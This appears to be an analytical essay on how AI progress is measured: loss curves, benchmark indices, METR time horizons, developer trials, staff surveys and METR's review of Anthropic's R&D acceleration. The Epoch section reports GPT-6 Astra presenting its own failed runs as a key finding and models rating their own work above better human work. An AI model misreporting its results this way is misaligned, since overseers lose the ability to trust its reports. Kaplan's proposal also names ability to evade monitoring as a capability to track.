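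Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity as a shared measure across companies. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since text the model can guess takes less space to store. He sees modern AI as mostly training better compressors and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. If new abilities emerge mainly from better compression, a company that tracks its models' loss can get warning of them even if nobody has thought of the right test.

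Pachocki backed the proposal with data that companies rarely share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same material from its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the early models' loss of about 0.9 means they typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent. At a loss of 0.7, that probability would be about 50 per cent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

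The figures alone give a strange history of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, though they are nearly three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

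Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 with its own loss curve and a warning about relying on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to it as the basis for a limit. The first is the omission of reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Epoch's public index gives very similar scores of 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

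OpenAI's models show an even larger gap between the two measures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so loss doesn't rank these models correctly by overall ability.

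Kaplan's second drawback is that a company can move the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but there may be subtler ones, and it may not always be clear whether a company is cheating or trying a new training method. Larsen et al. still think loss is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is at least a concrete quantity.

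Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If a model gives the right word a probability of one quarter and the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If the word is two tokens, each with a probability of one half, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the prediction is equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this effect, but each company also tests on its own code. For now, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily prepare a common set of text.

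The remaining drawback is that a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan therefore proposes measuring overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The new list partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained four days earlier that Anthropic preferred tests of capability to loss but had not named a concrete alternative. However, two of the list's three items are narrower than "AI progress", and the third is hard to measure, as METR's work inside Anthropic had shown a month before.

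### When the tests run out

Unlike loss, most benchmarks have an obvious ceiling. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects, is a typical example. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces its best score from 43.9 per cent to about 90 per cent. By then, researchers had found that 6.5 per cent of its questions were faulty. A perfect model that lost the mark on every faulty question would score 93.5 per cent. The last few points on such a test may measure luck, or how well a model guesses the examiners' mistakes.

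When models saturate an index's benchmarks, harder ones can be added, but somebody has to write them first. Saturation affects time horizons more directly, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail. Describing its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) conceded that even the new set had relatively few of these. By March, Cotra considered the set nearly saturated, which explains the huge range around Claude Opus 4.6's estimate. If a model succeeds at almost every task, the equation still gives a horizon, but a handful of failures on the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent, so one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* called for tasks that would take a person between 16 hours and five days.

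Saturation causes a particular problem for safety. Companies partly justify releasing a model by showing that its abilities stay below some level, and a benchmark supports that argument only if the model fails at it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Their answers can't have leaked, and their difficulty isn't limited by the ability of the person who wrote the test. But they are a poor way to compare one year with another, because nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, and a problem can't be reused once it has been solved.

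On 20 November 2026, METR published new tests of the abilities that matter most for automating AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still rated each task by how long it takes people, but added some tasks that are far longer than those in the original set and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

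Models did poorly on two of METR's new tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's own researchers scored, finding none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

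Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities in their full title as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks reduce saturation but are expensive to time, since a skilled person may need days or weeks for each one. METR then has to estimate the human time for more of them, and any error in those estimates directly affects the time horizon. Open-ended tasks are hard to measure because a computer can't check the answers. METR's own staff decided whether the evaluations were useful, so that part of the update is expert judgement expressed as a number.

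The contrast between the two kinds of task also affects how to read the older charts, because the checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify, and would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. The philosophy and evaluation tasks cannot yet show whether it does, because a single round of results shows how well models perform but not how fast they are improving. Models could be bad at such work and still be improving at it as fast as they did at coding.

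### Leaked answers and training towards the test

Benchmark questions often end up on the web, and companies train their models on much of the web. A model may then remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test and has memorised a random tenth of the answers. It gets that tenth right, plus 60 per cent of the rest, for a total of 64 per cent. An index that uses many benchmarks dilutes a leak in one of them. It offers much less protection if newer models have seen more of every test, because the leaks then raise scores across the index just as an improvement in capability would.

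Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents leaks, but a company can still train towards the test by using thousands of similar problems. Benchmarks also give developers fast, exact feedback on whether a change helped, which they lack for most of what people do at work. Progress on benchmarks should therefore be faster, on average, than progress on the skills that benchmarks leave out. Someone who uses benchmark progress to predict progress on those skills will be too optimistic, even if no company has cheated.

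Naam gives a rough idea of how large the gap might be. To extend METR's chart to newer models, people have converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. At an 80 per cent success rate, these horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those companies didn't use METR's tasks or method, so the ratios reflect differences in both the work and the measurement. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or three years of growth at METR's original pace.

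### Benchmarks made for the models of the day

Test makers aim for a difficulty that separates current models or the next few. This is sensible, but it means that the tests depend partly on the models they measure.

The researcher Gregory Lewis describes how differences in benchmark steepness could distort an index of AI progress. If progress were slowing, but each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and much steeper, so that a small gain in ability produced a large gain in score, raw scores would still rise quickly on one test after another. Conversely, if progress were speeding up while new benchmarks covered increasingly wide ranges of ability, scores might rise only at a steady pace.

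Epoch's equation is meant to distinguish these cases by estimating a slope as well as a difficulty for every benchmark. This works only if all benchmarks share the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that they do. For example, some tests have a block of easy questions and a block of nearly impossible ones, so scores would rise, stall and rise again. Real benchmarks follow the logistic curve to varying degrees, and without the assumption of a shared curve, the data no longer determine the distances between models.

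He applies the same doubt to the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. The two measures are not fully independent, because they rely on similar kinds of task, written at about the same time for the same models. A quirk of those tasks could have distorted both trends.

Comparing companies could help show whether the 2024 jump comes from the metric or from faster AI development. If it comes from the metric, weaker models from slower companies should show the jump later, when they reach the same scores. If AI development really sped up in 2024, most companies should show the jump at about the same date, whatever their scores. The comparison would be imperfect because slower companies copy the leaders' methods, but it would be better evidence than a second chart of the same leading models.

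### One picture on two axes

Epoch's chart of its index is close to a straight line, apart from a change of slope in 2024, and suggests steady improvement. METR's chart, which is plotted in hours, curves upwards so steeply that the latest models are far above all earlier ones. Lewis argues that the two charts may show the same trend on different scales.

This is because METR's equation has the logarithm of the time horizon where Epoch's has capability. If capability rises by a constant amount every year, the logarithm of the horizon also rises by a constant amount, and the horizon itself multiplies by the same factor every year. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of capability and as an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon.

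Measuring AI progress by the hours added to a time horizon gives some odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That seven-hour increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is one and a quarter doublings, which is fast for such a short time but not most of the progress in AI's history.

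The index is still only one possible axis, because its even spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well, and each would space the models a little differently. Lewis compares the index with IQ. Test designers make IQ scores follow a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by design, not because anyone discovered that they were. Loss has a well-defined unit, but a fall of 0.01 may not always bring the same gain in ability, and Pachocki himself argues that surprising things happen at certain levels.

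A model that scores clearly higher on a broad index is very probably more capable than one that scores lower, whichever curve one assumes. Lewis finds that index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so keeping only the order would barely change the look of the chart. This is a problem for measuring speed, because ranks depend on how many models are released. The same large advance would raise the newest model's rank by one if a company released it as a single model, but by a hundred if the company released it as a hundred small upgrades.

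Claims about pace, such as "progress doubled" or METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, depend on distances as well as rank. Under Lewis's argument, such claims can still be true, but only relative to a scale, so a careful writer should name the scale. For example, "the time horizon on METR's tasks doubled in five months" is precise and can be checked, while "AI became twice as good in five months" has no agreed meaning.

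I think he goes a little too far in calling his position one of despair, because people often care about a particular quantity rather than capability in general.

A manager deciding which jobs to give an AI model can use an estimate in hours directly, without asking whether the step from five to 12 hours is "really" larger than the step from one to five. The estimate has to be accurate and based on tasks that resemble the manager's own, but it doesn't have to measure intelligence on a universal scale.

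### What others can check and correct

Outsiders found nearly all the faults described so far because they could examine the numbers. Fithian took METR's tasks and results, dropped one of its assumptions and produced new time horizons. To compare these with METR's, Fithian hid some of the results, predicted them using each set of estimates and graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities. The new estimates scored better. METR had chosen a simple relationship between time and difficulty, and anyone can now see where that relationship breaks down and by how much.

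OpenAI's loss data drew similar criticism within days. Davidmanheim raised the problem of tokens the day Pachocki published. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it had little held-out material to test on. He also passes on a concern that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. OpenAI could check each of these objections by running its models again.

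Repeating a measurement also allows comparisons over time that people can't make from memory. OpenAI could run GPT-3.5 and its newest model, four years apart, on the same code under the same conditions. This works only until the test saturates, so it works best for measures such as loss that don't saturate quickly.

Agreement between separately built measures is also useful evidence, within limits. Anthropic built its index from Epoch AI's method and public data, then added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Both indices still put the three Sonnets in the same order with similar gaps, which suggests that the gains don't depend on Epoch's choice of tests. This agreement is weaker evidence about the size of the gains, because both indices use the same curve.

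## Cases where expert judgement and measurement disagreed

Anthropic's index and Epoch's use the same method, so both could fail to capture something that a person would notice at once. Comparing a metric with a person's judgement of roughly the same thing is a harder test of the metric and the judgement. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 allow this comparison.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also gave them and four other models tasks from its staff's work, and people marked the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

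The tests grew out of an experiment in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch called this kind of subjective evaluation underrated because all the benchmarks seemed to have the same bottlenecks. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version that followed in October. This version covers five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models must find the relevant background themselves. Graders use a rubric listing what they would check in a human employee's work. A model's score is the share of rubric items it gets right, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

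The items a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that it is two thirds of the way to completing the task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like that can make an experiment worthless even if most of the write-up is fine. Hong and her colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

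Epoch couldn't easily have saved money by using AI models for the marking, because Hong found in the November round that models rated their own output above better work by people.

In October, the leading models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks. Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives their index scores as 164 and 166. The two models were therefore about equally good both in the graders' judgement and on the index. Both companies' next models scored higher on the index, but in November only Anthropic's did better on Epoch's tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the same average as GPT-6 Astra. If Epoch kept the tasks and the marking the same, OpenAI's gain on the index came with no visible gain on this kind of work.

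One possible explanation for the gap is that the index draws mostly on work a computer can check. Hong and colleagues found models better at clearly defined jobs, such as data analysis, than at jobs that call for judgement. A less likely explanation is that a tie on the index can hide different strengths. Lee's separate scores for software engineering put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics. But the two models did equally well on Epoch's tasks, so different strengths don't always produce a gap.

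The hand-marked scores are also limited because they reflect the standards of one small organisation. A chart that Epoch's designers find cluttered might satisfy another employer. The choice of human standard matters too, since two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that no longer separate models is sensible, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, no model will ever pass any of the remaining ones, however much of Epoch's work AI has taken over. The number of tasks removed over a year could be as informative about progress as the average score on the remaining tasks.

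### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Epoch's graders could see what was wrong with a finished chart, but people find it much harder to judge how long a task would have taken if they had done it differently.

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded their time. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks would reflect the effect of AI and some chance, rather than the developers' choice of when to use it.

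Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought the saving had been 20 per cent. But the recorded times showed that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2 to 39 per cent. AI may therefore have slowed the developers down only slightly, but the data are hard to reconcile with a time saving of 20 per cent. The developers had relevant experience, since they had just done the work. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

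The result applies to a particular kind of work. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project that attempts to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Another participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back some tasks, including important or daunting ones that the developer didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and large open-ended ones that seemed a poor fit for the study. The same participant found it believable that AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier, but thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

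METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
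| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR warned against reading the table as evidence that AI had improved over a year from a hindrance to a modest help, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they were holding tasks back. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too.

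A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and 10 per cent less time with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI but only two hours with it. (One participant described avoiding that kind of task.) AI would save 40 of the 80 hours, or half the time, across all ten tasks. If the developer holds back the two long ones, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

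One developer also finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

METR therefore called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect of AI had changed. It still thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025, based largely on conversations with them. But it did not accept developers' own estimates of the size of the benefit, since the first trial had shown how unreliable those could be. This seems right, because a developer's refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is fairly strong evidence that AI is useful, but doesn't show whether it saves 20 per cent of the time or 60.

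METR could improve the design by choosing the tasks itself. Developers then couldn't hold any back, but the study would lose the realism of letting them work on their own projects. METR could also ask each developer to work either always with AI or never. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to take part.

METR continues to use surveys alongside such experiments. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and asked about speed and value separately. Speed and value can differ because people with AI may take on different work. A developer who uses AI to write ten small tools in a day might have needed two weeks to write them by hand, but wouldn't have bothered with most of them.

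### A staff survey in place of a test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models because they scored low enough on automated tests of research skills. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the cutoff Anthropic had set for ruling it out.

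The tests could no longer determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 staff members, most of them heavy users of its coding product. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed it.

In the same survey, the median respondent reported that AI had doubled their productivity, and the mean estimate was a more than threefold increase. A critic quoted in a forum post by wunan said that the company had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. The critic suspected that the productivity figures were inflated, but said that if they were accurate, even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. wunan didn't believe the figures, because METR's trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

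That objection doesn't apply equally to both results. If staff tend to overrate AI and still say it can't replace a junior colleague, their "no" is more convincing. But METR's trial measured time saved on short tasks, and people may have different biases when they judge whether a model could do a whole job. Staff also knew that a "yes" could make it harder for their employer to release the model.

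The small number of respondents also limits the survey. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with up to about 15 per cent of comparable staff disagreeing. That minority could include the people who had found the best ways to use the model, so a company might reasonably want to hear from them.

METR made some of these points when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used another staff survey for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, it objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace a researcher. Even a unanimous "no" on replacement would not rule out that acceleration.

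The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. They said they would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. They were persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that it had automated a key field of research. The staff were probably right, but nobody else had good reason to think so without outside measurement.

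A survey is also harder to interpret when the answers aren't unanimous. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers in a later survey thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. That person may have misunderstood the question or noticed something the other 17 missed. Counting the votes can't show which, but a long interview with that person or a trial of the model on their work might.

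### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the summer of 2026, the main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. The company's policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's reading of both versions. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

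In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

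The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but a firm threshold makes it seem important because "less than two" sounds safe while "roughly two" sounds like a reason to act. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the right response depends on whether the company must act once it has probably crossed the threshold or as soon as it plausibly has, and improving the index cannot settle that.

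METR's own estimate came from an eleven-week investigation that ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team worked from about 15 staff interviews, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so even the measured part of the work relied on Anthropic's scores.

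The results mix calculation and judgement:

| Quantity | METR's answer | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Calculated from benchmark scores |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Calculated |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Calculated |
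| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise | Judged from the index, interviews and internal data |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judged |

The interval around 1.9 understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the table comes from changing the assumed distribution of test-question difficulty. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so choosing 1.9 as the main figure took some judgement.

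METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case the acceleration in the company's own data is exaggerated. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that including those companies' models distorts the comparison. Also, if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

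Unreleased models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast". Mowshowitz's summary gives 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR said only that figures near either end would not surprise it. Nobody had calculated how often such a range would contain the right answer.

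#### How much of it AI caused

The 80 per cent estimate is the hardest to check. METR had data that let it confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but it had no similar data on how Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. It judged that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI explained most of the difference. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people now tried far more ideas, because experiments that used to take a day or two to set up had become much quicker to prepare. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

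Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined this guess with the doubling and concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches taking 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Even if the 80 per cent is exactly right, the same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall acceleration was 1.3, and 2.4 if it was 3. They then brought forward their forecasts of when AI would automate AI research to 2027. The forecasts depend on much else, but an important input was one team's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI had caused, which the team couldn't observe directly.

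Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls and the index also measured different things, since researchers can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

Cotra worked out how the two figures might be consistent. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their work must go four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra then raised this estimate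 to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Her result is close to the staff's figure of 12, which she calls surprising. It makes the poll look less implausible than a direct comparison with METR's doubling would suggest. But it is weak confirmation, because a true speed-up of five would also fit her initial range and would mean that the staff had overestimated the help they got by more than a factor of two.

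#### What the redactions changed

METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions protected confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, though he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

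The redactions most affected the parts of the report that rest on judgement. Cotra, who had no part in the project, points out that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Readers who have only the public report should therefore be less certain than the team was, even if they trust the team's honesty and skill.

METR disclosed some facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are still a poor substitute for having a second team examine the same evidence to see whether it reaches the same answer.

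### When one kind of evidence corrected the other

Measurement corrected judgement most when people were estimating a comparison they couldn't see. The developers in METR's first trial couldn't watch themselves do the same task without AI. Experts on AI progress had a similar difficulty in 2026, because much of the acceleration happened inside companies. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one either. The internal scores gave them a reason to change their minds, which using public models had not.

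Expert judgement corrected measurement when the experts knew something about how the numbers were produced. Developers told METR which tasks they were leaving out of its second trial, and without that information the results would have looked like a fair estimate of a small effect. Epoch's graders saw that a model's claimed discovery was its own error. In both cases the experts could point to a specific fault that other people could then look for, rather than just a feeling that the number was wrong.

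Knowing which way a result is biased can be useful even when the size of the bias is unknown. METR couldn't fix its second trial, but it could say that the missing tasks probably made AI look less helpful than it was. It couldn't do the same for the 1.4 and 1.9 in its Anthropic assessment, because it had a plausible reason to distrust each of them. More interviews with Anthropic's staff might not have helped, since they disagreed about the causes too. A trial in which some of the company's teams worked without AI for a few weeks would provide better evidence, although METR's experience suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.

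## What other fields found when judgement competed with formulas

Four cases from AI are too few to tell whether judgement or measurement usually does better. Psychologists have a much larger record, because they have been comparing the two since the middle of the last century. They started with practical problems, such as using a file of test scores and background facts to predict whether a patient will become violent or which university applicants will do well. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of making such predictions. In the clinical method, a person thinks about the file informally and sometimes discusses it with colleagues, while the mechanical method combines the facts using an equation or some other fixed rule.

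Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the first large comparison of clinicians and formulas in 1954. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he reviewed about 20 studies predicting outcomes that ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

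Meehl returned to the question with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). By then, the formula had matched or beaten the clinician in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons. They also argued that a fair comparison should give the person and the formula the same data and test the formula on new cases, since a formula can look more accurate than it is on the cases used to build it.

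*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard count, based on studies of human health and behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Depending on the analysis, the formula clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, and it was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It is safer to say that experts rarely beat formulas than to say that "formulas beat experts", as people often summarise this literature, because experts did about as well in nearly half of the studies. Formulas are also cheaper to use.

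### Why equal weights do so well

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula's exact weights matter surprisingly little. Regression, the usual way of building such a formula, finds the weights that best fit past cases. No clinician can do that in their head, but little of the formula's advantage comes from it.

One of Dawes's examples comes from the University of Oregon, whose psychology department had three facts about each applicant: an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades, and how selective the applicant's college was. Dawes calculated how well several predictions correlated with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, 0.38 for a regression formula, and 0.48 for adding up the three facts with equal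 weights. The 0.19 is shaky because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use, but he found the same pattern elsewhere.

Facts measured on different scales must be converted to a common scale before they can be added up. Dawes describes one applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Each number is converted to its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out the numbers are). Suppose exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 100, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant then gets 1.0 for the exam and −0.8 for grades, a total of 0.2. The second gets 0.3 and 0.8, a total of 1.1, and ranks higher. If the exam counts double, the second applicant still ranks higher, by 1.4 to 1.2. The order changes only if the exam counts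 more than about 2.3 times as much as grades.

This holds fairly generally. If two facts X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, even though the first gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores often do, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

Dawes compared the methods in several studies:

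| What people predicted | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
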